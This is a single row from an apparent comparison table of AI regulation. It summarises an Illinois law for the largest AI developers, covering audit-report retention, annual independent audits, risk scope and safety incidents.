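| Illinois law: the largest AI developers | The audit report, for the model's life plus five years | Annual independent audit | Risks covered by the developer's own framework | Safety incidents | Yes, but not on infrastructure operators |
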